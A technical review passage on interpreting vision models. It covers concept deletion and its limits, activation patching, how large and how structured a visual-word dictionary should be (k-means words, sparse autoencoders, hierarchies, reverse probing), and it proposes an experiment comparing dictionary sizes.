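The substitution problem, where windows stand in for wheels, also affects fixed classifiers. *Which Visual Features* deletes words in order of their ratings, and in several cases the loss nearly levels off after two or three words. With SwAV, for example, deleting more shape words adds little to the loss. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint deletion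 changes a classifier's answer. For some ship photographs, deleting "bay" and "countryside" together changed the answer. A study that deletes one concept at a time misses such pairs.

Their results also varied greatly with the method of deletion. For photographs that a ResNet-18 correctly classified as cars, one search algorithm found an average of about 1,600 such sets per photograph with a simple orthogonal projection, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. SPLiCE rebuilds each vector from a few concepts before deleting any. With another network, VGG19, the rebuilding alone often changed the classifier's prediction. Any study of deletion should therefore also run its method without deleting anything.

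### What linear deletion leaves behind

The methods so far block only linear probes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate words with a male bias from words with a female bias. Its accuracy was 100% before 35 rounds of INLP and 49.3% afterwards. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the same projected vectors 85.0% of the time.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a nonlinear alternative. The method trains a neural network as the probe and moves each vector according to the gradient of the network's output, so different vectors can move in different directions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear probe, without damaging the other information in the vectors, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

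This objection matters less for the image study because the ImageNet layer is linear, so it can't use traces that only a nonlinear classifier can read. The objection would become serious if someone deleted visual words from an earlier layer of ResNet-50, because later nonlinear layers could recover them.

Deleting a word from the final vector has a different limit, because earlier layers have already processed the word. Grass may have changed how the network represents the animal standing on it, and deleting the linear signal for grass doesn't reverse that change. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured how this kind of influence spreads through image classifiers. They paired each photograph with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the background behind a bird. They then ran the original through the network and, at one layer, replaced the activations at the cue's location with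 those from the copy.

Their measure compares the effect of this replacement with the effect of removing the cue from the photograph:

W = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

If the class score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after the replacement, W is 3/4, so the replacement undoes three quarters of the cue's effect. W stayed high early in the network, even after the cue's traces had begun to spread to other locations. In later layers it fell and stayed low, so replacing the activations where the cue had been no longer undid its effect on the answer.

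The same kind of pairing would be a useful check on amnesic probing with visual words. A researcher could replace the grass in a photograph with another plausible surface, run both versions through the whole network, and measure the change in the ImageNet score. This test needs no linear deletion, and the change in score would reflect everything the network computed from the grass. As with Semantic Odd Man Out, visible seams could distort the result, so the test would also need same-word replacements, in which other grass replaces the original.

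## How small and how structured the vocabulary must be

Every probing score and deletion loss in the visual-word studies depends on a dictionary, and nobody has shown that its size is right. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues fixed the extended version at 50 words to keep the surveys feasible and did not tune the number. Even so, the volunteers rated only 20 of the words.

It is an open question how small and simply structured a vocabulary can be and still give scores and model rankings that another reasonable dictionary would reproduce. The answer depends on what the words are for, because different uses favour different sizes. Training a probe requires labels that are true of some photographs and false of others. People need words that they can recognise and name. A dictionary meant to describe a representation should also cover most of what the representation encodes.

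### How often each word occurs

Suppose each of a photograph's 145 superpixels (15 + 50 + 80) is equally likely to belong to any of k words, independently of the others. A given word then appears in the photograph with probability

p = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^145

The last column of the table gives the information in one yes/no label. This is 1 bit when the label is true of half the photographs, and it falls towards 0 when the label is true of nearly all or nearly none of them.

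| Words in the dictionary | Photographs that contain a given word | Distinct words per photograph | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 47 | 0.30 bits |
| 210 | 50% | 105 | 1.00 bits |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 135 | 0.57 bits |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 144 | 0.11 bits |

If all words were used equally often, 50 words would be far too few for Word Content, because almost every photograph would contain almost every word. Sentence Length, the number of distinct words in a photograph, would also fail with 50 words, because nearly every photograph would have a length between 44 and 50. It would fail with 10,000 words too, because the length would just be the number of superpixels, which SLIC's settings determine.

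Real photographs don't use the words evenly. In the extended version, the six equal-sized bins for Sentence Length have limits between 18 and 28 distinct words, so a typical photograph contains about 23 of the 50 words, instead of the 47 that even use would give. This is partly because patches repeat within a photograph, since a lawn can supply 30 patches of grass, and partly because some words are common across the collection and others are rare.

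The size of this gap depends on which superpixels are counted. Even use would give 32 distinct words if only the 50-piece segmentation is counted, and 40 if only the 80-piece one is. The 15-piece segmentation can't be the only one counted, because no photograph could then reach 18 words. The observed 23 is below the even-use figure in all the remaining cases, so the conclusion holds. Anyone comparing dictionaries of different sizes should still check in the code which superpixels are counted and keep that choice fixed.

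If a typical photograph contains 23 of 50 words, the average word occurs in 46% of photographs, which is close to ideal for a yes/no probe. The group did not tune the vocabulary size, so 50 looks like a lucky choice in this respect. But the average could also be 46% if 25 words each occurred in 90% of photographs and the other 25 each occurred in 2%, and both kinds make poor labels. Publishing the frequency of every word would show how the frequencies are distributed.

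The same figures give a rough forecast for larger dictionaries. About 30 independent superpixels would produce 23 distinct words out of 50. If that number stayed at 30, a word would occur in 3% of photographs with 1,000 words and in 0.3% with 10,000. But a larger dictionary would split the lawn into several kinds of grass, so the true frequencies should lie between these figures and those in the table.

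A word that occurs in 0.3% of images appears in only 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. The standard error of an AUC of 0.80 is then about 0.02, as large as the whole range of Word Content scores among the four models in the extended version. Averaging over thousands of words would reduce the error of a model's overall score, but the score for any one word would be too noisy to rank the models.

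Large dictionaries can also contain many words that go unused. *Efficient Online Inference of Vision Transformers by Training-Free Tokenization* (Gee, Li and colleagues, 2024) used visual words to reduce the power that vision transformers consume. Gee and colleagues cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, clustered the squares by their pixel values into 100, 1,000 or 10,000 words, and merged the squares of an image that matched the same word. Some words matched far more squares than others. In the larger dictionaries, many words matched nothing in any of the data sets, and they suggested pruning these.

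Their words came from raw pixels and mostly show colours and edges, so the shares of unused words may be different for superpixels that a network has embedded. Their matching rule is still worth copying because it leaves a square unmatched if its cosine distance to the nearest word exceeds 0.1, while the visual-word labelling has no such cut-off.

A simple way to report a dictionary's effective size is to convert the entropy of its word frequencies into an equivalent number of equally common words. Suppose that, in a dictionary of 1,000 words, 50 words cover 90% of all superpixels and the other 950 share the rest. Its entropy is 4.53 in natural units, and e^4.53 is about 93. Most of its labels therefore come from a vocabulary little larger than the one Basaj and colleagues used in 2021.

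### How many words people can handle

The best evidence from human participants comes from an experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in the same study that compared explanations from two photograph collections. They showed ten photographs to each of 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photograph, most participants saw a list of named concepts, such as "bed" or "lamp", and marked each one as present or absent. The interface combined these marks into scores for four possible scenes, and the participant then guessed which scene the network had predicted.

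Ramaswamy and colleagues gave separate groups 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each scene.

| What participants saw | Concepts present that they recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
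| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants with longer lists missed more of what was in the picture. They also spent less time on each entry, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so fatigue or haste may explain part of the drop. Scores varied widely between people, with standard deviations of 25 to 28 points. If the four groups were about the same size, the gap between 8 and 32 concepts is a little over twice its standard error, so the gap is believable but its size is uncertain.

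Longer lists of concepts did not improve guesses about the network, and even a list of 8 concepts beat plain examples by less than five percentage points. Random guessing among four scenes would be right 25% of the time.

In the second part, participants saw how much accuracy an explanation gains as its list of concepts grows, and chose the length they preferred. 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32. They note that most participants knew little about machine learning, and that developers looking for a bug might accept longer lists.

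The experiment measured how many entries people can check against one photograph at one sitting, so the limit of 32 words applies to what a person reads about a single photograph, not to the whole vocabulary. A list of the 23 or so words in a typical photograph would be within the limit, but a checklist of all 50 words would exceed it. Volunteers who describe visual words look at one word at a time, so the size of the vocabulary hardly affects the difficulty of each judgement.

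Volunteers don't have to rate every word, which weakens the argument that a dictionary must be small to keep surveys manageable. If all forty volunteers in the extended study rated all 20 words on six features, they gave 4,800 ratings. Doing the same for 10,000 words would take 2.4 million. But a random sample of 1,000 words with five ratings each takes only 5,000, and it estimates the share of understandable words to within about three percentage points, whatever the size of the dictionary. Sampling leaves some words unnamed, though, and someone who wants to read the words in a particular photograph would need names for all of them.

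### The case for thousands of words

Fifty yes/no labels can describe only a small part of a representation with 2,048 numbers. Researchers who want fuller coverage now usually build the vocabulary with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few entries from a long list. For a patch vector z, it computes

h = top-n(ReLU(W z + b)) and ẑ = D h

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and top-n keeps the n largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each position in h corresponds to a word, and the matching column of D is that word's direction. Training adjusts W, b and D to bring ẑ close to z. If "grass" has the direction (1, 0) and "shadow" has (0, 1), a patch with the vector (0.9, 0.4) is represented as 0.9 grass plus 0.4 shadow, whereas k-means would assign it to only one of the two words.

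Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 words on patch vectors from CLIP, a vision transformer that learned from pairs of photographs and captions. They first smoothed the vectors so that patches of the same object had similar ones. About 12 words are active per patch. A linear layer that received only the words' activations classified 78.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, against 80.2% for a linear probe on CLIP itself. On a data set of scenes, the layer scored 55.4% and the probe 55.1%. The words therefore keep nearly everything that a linear classifier needs, although a layer with 8,192 inputs also has more weights to fit than the probe.

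They had five people rate the consistency of each of 1,000 words, using the photographs that activated it most strongly. The annotators judged more than half of the words mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of their ratings were at least "somewhat consistent". When other annotators named the words themselves, their names were closer to the automatic ones than randomly drawn names were, which is a weak test. Showing only the strongest examples also makes a word look more consistent than it is, because a word that responds strongly to sailboats may respond weakly to tents and shark fins. A probe would have to predict those weak cases too, unless the researcher sets the threshold for "present" high enough to exclude them.

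Wittenmayer and colleagues also varied the vocabulary size. As it grew from about 4,000 to 8,000 to 16,000 words, classification accuracy rose, but a score for how consistently each word marks similar regions fell. Accuracy at outlining objects was highest with about 8,000 words, at 41.3 against 41.1 and 40.8 for the other two sizes. These differences are small, so the choice of size matters little for performance in this range. The comparison doesn't include vocabularies of 50 or 100 words, where the trade-off would probably be much sharper.

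People also seem to understand such dictionaries better than the network's own neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports three online experiments with 481 people on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16. Participants had to recognise the common pattern in a set of images and find it in new ones. They did this more reliably for dictionary entries than for single neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was the more interpretable network only when the comparison used dictionaries. The choice of vocabulary can therefore reverse a ranking of models, which is the worry about the four self-supervised networks.

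*Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) has the largest vocabulary among these studies and the best data on word frequency. Han and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 18,432 words on ImageNet patches from SigLIP2, another model trained on photographs and text. They used the words to search for images, with a formula from text search that gives rare words more weight. The network cuts each image into 729 patches and keeps 16 words per patch. An average image has about 3,100 different words, or 17% of the vocabulary, and Han and colleagues then keep only the 16 strongest words per image.

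This filter left between 527 and 3,240 words in use on seven image collections, which covered birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food. Fewer than 2% of those words occurred in more than half of a collection's images, and at least 96% occurred in fewer than about one image in seven. The frequencies followed a steeper curve than word frequencies in text, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. This pattern suits a stop list like Sivic and Zisserman's.

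With sixteen visual words per image, the 200 best matches included an image of the right class for at least 99.3% of queries in every collection. The first match was much less reliable. On birds, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 77% for a search with SigLIP2's full vectors.

Han and colleagues also raised the number of words per patch from 16 to 128 in a smaller vocabulary. The share of correct first matches on birds fell from 50.8% to 3.8%, because most words now appeared in most images and no longer distinguished one image from another.

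A vocabulary that works for search can still be unsuitable for probing. Keeping 16 of the 18,432 words per image means the average word labels 0.09% of images, or about 43 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Keeping all 3,100 active words per image would raise that average to 17%, which is enough for a probe, but many of those words may have fired by chance on a few patches. A researcher would have to choose a threshold between the two and report how the scores change with it.

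Autoencoders raise a second difficulty for comparisons. Wittenmayer and colleagues and Han and colleagues learned their words from the model they were describing. Using such a dictionary to compare SimCLR v2 with SwAV would lose the independence that GoogLeNet provides. The obvious compromise is to train the autoencoder on a labelling network that isn't among the models under study. This autoencoder would replace k-means, keep the independence, and allow a superpixel to have several words.

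### Flat lists, rated features and hierarchies

The 50 visual words form a flat list, so the dictionary does not record that "grass" is closer to "leaves" than to "wheel". This keeps the probing simple, but every probe must use the dictionary's level of detail. If the dictionary has a single word for all vegetation, probes cannot test for moss specifically, and if it has ten words for kinds of grass, probing any photograph of a lawn requires telling them apart.

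The group added structure afterwards through the volunteers' ratings on Marr's six features. These groups can answer questions about kinds of visual information, such as whether a model encodes lines better than textures. They don't relate the words to each other, because gravel and fur can both rate high on texture and have nothing else in common. With only five words per feature, one unusual word also makes up a fifth of the sample. A larger dictionary is clearly better for comparing features. If volunteers rated 600 words, each feature could have 100 words of its own, and the error from the choice of words would shrink by a factor of about 4.5.

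A hierarchy instead links general words to more specific ones, as "boat" to "sailboat". Wittenmayer and colleagues encouraged this during training by nesting the vocabulary. The first block of words has to reconstruct each patch as well as it can alone, then the first two blocks together, and so on, so the early words become general and the later ones add detail. To find the links, they computed for each pair of words

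C(i, j) = (strength of word j on patches where word i is also active) / (total strength of word j)

Word i counts as a parent of word j if C(i, j) exceeds a threshold. Suppose "sailboat" is active on three patches with strengths 5, 3 and 2, and "boat" is also active on the first two. Then C(boat, sailboat) is 8/10, or 0.8. If "boat" has a total strength of 40 across all photographs, with 6 of that on sailboat patches, then C(sailboat, boat) is 6/40, or 0.15. With a threshold of 0.7, "boat" is a parent of "sailboat" and not the reverse.

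Cows usually stand in fields, so counting over whole photographs might make "field" a parent of "cow". Counting within patches makes this less likely because the two words rarely share a patch. Annotators rated most of the resulting pairs as mostly or fully related. For pairs that people had found consistent and related, a language model's judgments of direction matched 79.8% of the links.

Links also help with naming. A specific word often stores only what distinguishes it from its parent, and the nearest dictionary name for that difference can be meaningless. Wittenmayer and colleagues therefore add the parents' directions to the word's own direction before looking for the closest name.

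The visual-word method could use the idea with few changes. Each superpixel has only one word, so two words never share a patch in the sense above. But the three segmentations overlap, so every pixel belongs to a large, a medium and a small superpixel. If small patches with the word "spoke" nearly always lie inside larger patches with the word "wheel", then "wheel" is a good candidate for its parent.

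Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, worked in the other direction, from general concepts supplied by people to finer ones found by an algorithm. They trained a network to predict labelled concepts such as "contains vegetables", collected its internal vectors for photographs where the concept was present, and ran a sparse autoencoder on those vectors alone. The resulting sub-concepts, such as "contains onions", occur only when the parent does. They did the same for photographs without the concept, then trained a second network to predict the parents and sub-concepts together.

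Twenty people judged the sub-concepts found on ImageNet, which CLIP had named. They accepted a sub-concept as an example of its parent, or as the same thing, 67.9% of the time, against 4.0% for random words. They agreed that a photograph showed its assigned sub-concept in 54.8% of cases, against 0.9% for random photographs. A "no" in this second test could mean that CLIP chose the wrong name or that the photograph was assigned to the wrong sub-concept, and these errors would need different fixes.

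Accuracy on ImageNet barely changed. The hierarchical network reached 78%, compared with 79% for the same kind of network without sub-concepts and 77% for an ordinary one. On five smaller data sets, the networks predicted the sub-concepts with average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. Those averages include only sub-concepts that corresponded to a known concept with an AUC above 0.7.

A hierarchy of visual words would need a different scoring rule, because a probe can score well on a specific word by detecting only its parent. Suppose grass occurs in 40% of photographs and dry grass in 5%. A probe that detects grass perfectly but doesn't distinguish dry from green gives the same high score to every photograph with grass. Its AUC for dry grass is 0.82, above most of the published Word Content scores. A fair test would compute the AUC for dry grass only among photographs that contain some kind of grass,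 where this probe would score 0.5.

*Bag of Bags* (Gogawale, Grudka and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops the shared dictionary. Its task is to find which fragments from the Cairo Genizah, a store of medieval manuscripts, once belonged together. It clusters the letter shapes of each fragment separately, so every image has its own small vocabulary, and compares fragments by how closely their vocabularies match. The best version ranked a true match first for 78.4% of queries, against 73.9% for the best shared dictionary. The collection has only 287 images, so that lead amounts to a handful of queries.

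Of the vocabulary sizes tested, from 8 to 64 entries per image, 32 worked best, which is roughly the number of letter forms in the script. A good vocabulary for handwriting is about as big as this natural inventory, but photographs of a thousand kinds of object have no comparable number to aim for. Separate vocabularies for each image are also useless for Word Content because, as with raw superpixels, their words don't recur across images.

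### Probing in reverse

Coverage is hard to judge from ordinary probes, because each one tests whether a representation contains a single word and reveals nothing about what lies outside the dictionary. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) instead predicts the representation from the labels. If a photograph's labelled concepts are enough to predict its vector, the concepts account for most of what the vector encodes.

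To compare models whose vectors have different scales, they first quantise the vectors, which means that they replace each one with the group it falls into. They then measure the mutual information between the concepts and the groups:

I = H(group) − H(group | concepts)

H(group) is the uncertainty about a photograph's group before anyone sees the concepts, and H(group | concepts) is the uncertainty left afterwards. With four equally common groups, H(group) is 2 bits. If a classifier that receives the concepts needs 1.2 bits on average to specify the group, the concepts supply at least 0.8 bits, or 40% of the total. They may supply more, because a better classifier might need fewer bits.

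Reverse probing can also use combinations of concepts. An ordinary probe for "dog and sofa and window" needs many photographs containing all three, and most such combinations are too rare. A reverse probe takes all the labels as input together, so it can learn each concept's contribution from every photograph that contains it.

The method ranks models similarly, but not identically, to linear probing, and models trained by clustering generally score as more interpretable. In the visual-word studies, by contrast, SwAV, the only clustering method of the four, never scored highest on any probe. The difference may come from the labels, since Laina and colleagues used annotated concepts instead of GoogLeNet's visual words. The measure may also give higher scores to models like SwAV, whose training already sorts images into groups, because their vectors lose less information when quantised. Running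 both kinds of probe on the same models with the same labels would separate these explanations.

To find how large the vocabulary must be, a researcher can use reverse probing to compute the share of H(group) that 50, 200 or 1,000 visual words explain and see where the gains flatten. If 1,000 words explained 45% and 200 explained 43%, the extra 800 would add little. The number of quantised groups and the method used to form them must stay the same throughout. The reverse probe must also be scored on photographs it was not trained on, because a probe with thousands of inputs can otherwise appear to explain more than it does.

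### An experiment on size and structure

Such a test takes little compute with the extended version's procedure, because changing how the 6,000 concepts merge into words doesn't change which concept is nearest to a superpixel. SLIC and GoogLeNet therefore have to process ImageNet's roughly 186 million training superpixels only once, and each new dictionary after that needs only a lookup table from concepts to words.

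The vocabulary sizes could be 25, 50, 200 and 1,000 words, plus all 6,000 concepts unmerged. For a flat dictionary, k-means groups the concepts separately at each size. For a hierarchical dictionary, an algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one is left. Cutting the resulting tree at different heights gives vocabularies in which every narrower word falls within a broader one. Comparing the two dictionaries at the same size would isolate the effect of structure. For each type of dictionary, the probes for one model would need 7,275 outputs, or about 15 million weights, which is small by current standards.

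One of the three most important measurements is selectivity against random groups of concepts that occur equally often. Selectivity must be close to zero at both extremes of dictionary size, because a single-word dictionary leaves nothing to predict, and in a dictionary of unmerged concepts, a random "group" of one concept is as coherent as a real one. It should therefore peak in between, and the position of the peak would be a better reason for choosing a size than the cost of a survey.

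Measuring naming agreement takes two tasks. In the first, about 20 people could each write a one-word name for up to 100 sampled visual words per vocabulary size, looking at randomly chosen patches instead of the most typical ones. The score is the share of people who give the most common name or a synonym, as in ACE's naming test. Very fine visual words may be easy to name but impossible to tell apart, so that people call five different ones "grass". The second task, a matching test like that of Grobrügge and colleagues, would detect this if the five candidates were closely related visual words.

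The last thing to measure is whether the ranking of models stays the same as dictionary size changes. Four models have only 24 possible rankings, so two dictionaries would give the same one by chance about once in 24 tries. Testing about 20 models with comparable training would give a much firmer answer. Rankings will also shift somewhat when a dictionary is rebuilt at the same size, so only larger shifts count as an effect of size.

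If the ranking of models settled by 200 words and selectivity peaked nearby, a flat dictionary of a few hundred words would be enough to compare them, and 50 might also be enough. If the ranking kept changing up to 1,000 words, which network encodes visual words best would depend on the dictionary size, and papers would need to report that size with every score.
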